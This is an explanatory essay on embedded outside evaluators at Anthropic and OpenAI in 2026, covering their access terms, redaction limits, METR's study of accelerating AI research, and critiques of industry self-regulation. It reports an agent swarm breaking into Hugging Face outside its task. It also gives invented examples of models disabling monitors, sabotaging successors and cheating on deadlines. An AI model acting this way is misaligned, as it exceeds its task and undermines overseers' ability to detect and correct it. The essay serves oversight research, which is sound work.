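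Exempting small companies would help them too, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a dangerous model before selling anything. Amodei's computing-power threshold would cover that start-up, but it would also subject some young companies to the same tests as Anthropic.

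## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's, but belongs to an outside organisation that publishes its own conclusions. An auditor, by contrast, usually checks a company's claims against a standard and then leaves. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements for embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, although no law required them to. The two companies set rather different limits on what evaluators can see and say.

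### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei prompted the change with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the entire internet.

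As a first step, Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. If companies agree to slow down, each will want to know whether the others are doing so, and Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying this. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies.

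Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). External testing doesn't solve this problem, because testers usually see only the final checkpoint. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

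Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The daily work may be similar, since both sit among the staff and read internal documents. But a bank supervisor works for a government agency that can demand records, fine the bank or restrict its business, while an AI evaluator can only ask for records and publish what it finds.

Other company leaders quickly supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access.

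Six companies made a more formal promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

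According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, because a company could plausibly keep it by inviting an audit firm in for three weeks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report, six METR employees could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in the spring, so this is an improvement. But it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic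 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

OpenAI followed on 16 November, choosing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Questions | Publication |
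|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools and systems, close to what the company's own risk team has | Ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
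| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in that run | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect faults such as deception | One report, with redactions and nothing about unreleased models |
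| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's assignment at OpenAI is limited to a training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, but within it METR can set its own priorities, search the records and design new experiments when something looks odd. METR also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the two organizations have tentatively agreed to another test.

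Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work shouldn't count as independent scrutiny in the same sense as the others' work.

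### What the evaluators may publish

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

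This rule is a fair protection for OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it works badly for decisions that leave no record. If a manager tells staff in a meeting to ignore a warning, Apollo would need OpenAI's permission to mention it even if it had three witnesses.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which the paper calls "meta-transparency".

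Transluce has agreed to similar restrictions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover nearly anything an embedded evaluator learns, but Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

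The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and one of the best reasons to work inside a company is that its staff may use a model for months before the public does. If Transluce found that this model often deceived people, it could not publish the result. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report and can also hear Transluce's disputes about access. Someone besides OpenAI's managers would therefore know about the result, but the public, other AI companies and probably most regulators would not.

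### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall far short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assignments are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

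Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue. That could discourage an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want a manager to know. Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, but this seems hard if the researchers must know in advance whom to ask.

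OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use an established process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, since hardly any outsiders had previously been able to examine the checkpoints and records of a frontier training run.

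This is still not the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. But he points out that OpenAI now presents it as fulfilling the Accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the company will treat the pilot as a step towards the pledge and not as a replacement for it. Transluce expects broader and deeper access for a second assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of whether OpenAI does so.

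Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Current employees may be wary also because OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. He also believed the company had punished him for warning its board about poor security. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. Whoever was right, an employee who remembers the dispute would want clear written protection before telling an evaluator anything awkward.

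### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published five conditions two months before OpenAI announced its programme. More than 100 people signed them, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which stand to benefit from good terms.

| Condition | What it requires | How the arrangements compare |
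|---|---|---|
| Independence | The evaluator keeps editorial control, has no other significant business with the company, and gets no payment that depends on its findings | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic for its first embedded study |
| Variety | Several organisations with different expertise, which can say where they disagree | OpenAI has four, and Anthropic has three and is talking to others |
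| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms, with brief redaction only to protect critical interests | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Protection | No retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | No central fund for evaluators exists yet |
| Access | The same systems, data and spaces as senior employees who do similar work, and private talks with staff | Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI |

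Anthropic's other evaluators are SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture expanded a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude, which seems to conflict with the forum's ban on other significant business. Accenture is much too big to depend on Anthropic for its income, but its consultants would still rather not upset a partner.

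GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in the same month as the forum's letter, goes further by recommending that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would start by assessing how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. A six-week pilot can reveal existing problems, but not ones that OpenAI introduces after it ends.

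### METR's study of research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first large study from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If each model helps researchers build the next one faster, models could become dangerous before anyone has worked out how to control them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and how much staff used AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

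*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR therefore had less access in this study than the term "employee-like" might suggest.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen in two periods:

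$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, the speed-up would be 1.9. METR's main estimate was also 1.9, which means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two.

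| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the analyst's choices. The lowest estimates those choices produce show hardly any speed-up. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Still, every version of the analysis gives a number above 1, and METR also had interviews and other internal data to draw on.

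Factors other than AI, such as more chips or staff, could have caused part of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, a twofold speed-up would have been about 1.2-fold without AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

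The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and answers. AP (2026) left this out when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A model can improve twice as fast at coding problems without becoming useful twice as fast in an ordinary office, where much of the difficulty is finding out what people want. But much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, so the narrower claim is still worrying. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

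### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

This reason has merit, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its speed would help competitors do the same, and faster AI research is the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

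METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the omissions matter more, because outsiders can't check whether another team would have reached a different conclusion. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, an honest evaluator's summary would have been nearly as good as the original.

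Some of the withheld evidence could perhaps be published later. The forum's letter proposes a time limit on redaction, and information about research methods quickly loses its commercial value because AI companies replace their models every few months. A commitment to publish the evidence after a year would do fairly little harm to Anthropic's business and would let others check METR's judgement, though too late to affect this year's decisions.

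### Testing stated claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims about safety, as an auditor would, and publish the results. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make confidently before it can safely continue. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods developers use to align and control it or its successors. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what might refute each claim.

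| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The model got a higher reward after it disabled a monitor |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | The model sabotages its successor in a test designed by the evaluators |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | The records show one attempt |
| Developers would detect subversive reasoning | In a trial, the model plans sabotage and the monitor misses it |

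The claims depend on each other. If a model attempted subversion three times during internal use, and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that the records showed nothing would be 12.5%. A clean record is therefore good evidence only if Apollo has also established that the monitors work.

Setting the claims in advance makes it harder for a company to change what is being investigated when it dislikes the findings. Evaluators could also investigate the same four claims at several companies and compare the results. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo investigate all four, with nearly the same wording Apollo first used.

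### Investigating freely and publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes for herself, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying and auditing companies' safety claims. She objects that the claims are vague and leave out important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by thinking of ways things could be going wrong, looking for evidence in whatever way seems promising, and publishing as much of it as possible.

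She calls the last part evidence transparency and gives three reasons for it. AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from published reports, so a company can copy a rival's safety methods only if the reports are detailed enough. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator did careful work or was too friendly to the company, which they can't do if it publishes only its verdict.

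Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks anyone who read the report carefully could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers would have to trust METR's honesty but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Her objection to testing claims is strongest when the company writes them. Apollo avoided much of this problem by writing its own claims, but people can still disagree about how strong a test must be before a clean result counts. The four claims about subversion also don't cover a model that makes a catastrophic mistake without trying to subvert anything. An open-ended investigation could find problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. But investigators could also spend months on an interesting question and leave an important one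 unanswered, and their results would be hard to compare between companies.

A sensible programme would use both investigators and auditors. Investigators would look for unfamiliar problems, and once they understood one well enough, auditors could turn it into a claim to check at every company. METR's work on OpenAI's training run is closer to Cotra's design, while Apollo's work at OpenAI follows Apollo's own design.

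Redaction is a bigger problem for Cotra's design than for Apollo's. She wrote in September that METR's aim was evidence transparency, but six weeks later METR had to publish its Anthropic study without most of its best evidence. Deeper access may make this problem worse, because the documents most informative about a company's research are often the ones its competitors would most like to read. Under Apollo's design, readers can still learn something from a verdict on a precise claim when the evidence is redacted, but they have to trust Apollo much more.

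### Friends inside the company

The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under similar rules.

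Experience in banking suggests that working inside a company makes evaluators more likely to defer to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim found that they had deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him that this had set in within three weeks of starting the job. This happened even though the supervisors had legal powers and government salaries, and many of them had not known the bankers beforehand.

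METR's record so far is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument. Two months after the post, METR, working inside Anthropic, concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had said they hadn't crossed. An evaluator anxious to please its host could easily have called the matter too uncertain to judge. But social pressure is less likely to make evaluators lie than to affect which questions they pursue and how much benefit of the doubt they give, and readers can't see those choices in a finished report.

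Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, which removes a financial motive but doesn't address friendships. It would also help to rotate staff, as audit firms must rotate partners, and to have a second organisation examine the same question. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and many know each other. A rule strict enough to satisfy Gyges might disqualify most of the best candidates for the next few years.

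### When the company can withdraw its consent

Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave. Gyges finds the comparison with bank supervisors misleading because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei's plan more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race.

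If Anthropic expelled METR, journalists and investors would ask what METR had found, because Anthropic has publicly promised ongoing access. OpenAI could end its arrangement more quietly by not renewing its pilots, which run for a fixed period. This gives the evaluators the same reason to be lenient as auditors who hope to be rehired.

Amodei agrees that voluntary promises aren't enough. His September essay called on governments to require the same step from other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. A legal requirement would answer the most serious part of the objection, provided that the government or an independent body also chose the evaluators.

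This is still an outline, and lawmakers may take years to pass something like it, if they ever do. For now, Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can tell the public, regulators and Anthropic's own staff things they wouldn't otherwise know, and some of those people have power over the company.

### Small teams

Six people from METR are examining a company that has recruited thousands. American regulators keep dozens of examiners at some of the largest banks, whose business changes much more slowly.

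Evaluators don't need as many people as the company, because checking a result usually takes less work than producing it. They can also use AI to read records that would take people years to read. METR did this with free model access from Anthropic. This was practical, but evaluators who want to know whether Claude hides its intentions shouldn't rely only on Claude to search the records. A model from another company would be safer, although Anthropic might be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its confidential data.

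A small team should state clearly what it left out. METR could not conclude from a study of research speed that Anthropic's security is good, but readers may easily assume that evaluators who spent months in the building would have noticed any serious problem. Giving a separate assurance level for each question would help prevent this misunderstanding.

### Access and evidence

Companies tend to advertise how much access they have given evaluators, which is easier to describe than what the evaluators learned. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Evaluators could read every document in a company and still not know whether its model is dangerous, if nobody has run the experiment needed to find out.

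Access also helps outsiders only if evaluators turn it into evidence and the company lets them publish it. METR produced evidence at Anthropic but could publish only part of it. Transluce may have the same problem at OpenAI with anything it learns about unreleased models. It would therefore make sense to judge these programmes by the evidence that reaches the public rather than by the number of desks and laptops evaluators receive.

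Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests could get around some of the secrecy. Suppose METR notices in Anthropic's private records that a model cheats when a task has a tight deadline. Anthropic could reasonably redact the records, but METR could write a new test with invented tasks and publish it. Anyone could then run the test on the released model, and on OpenAI's and Google's models, without seeing a confidential document.
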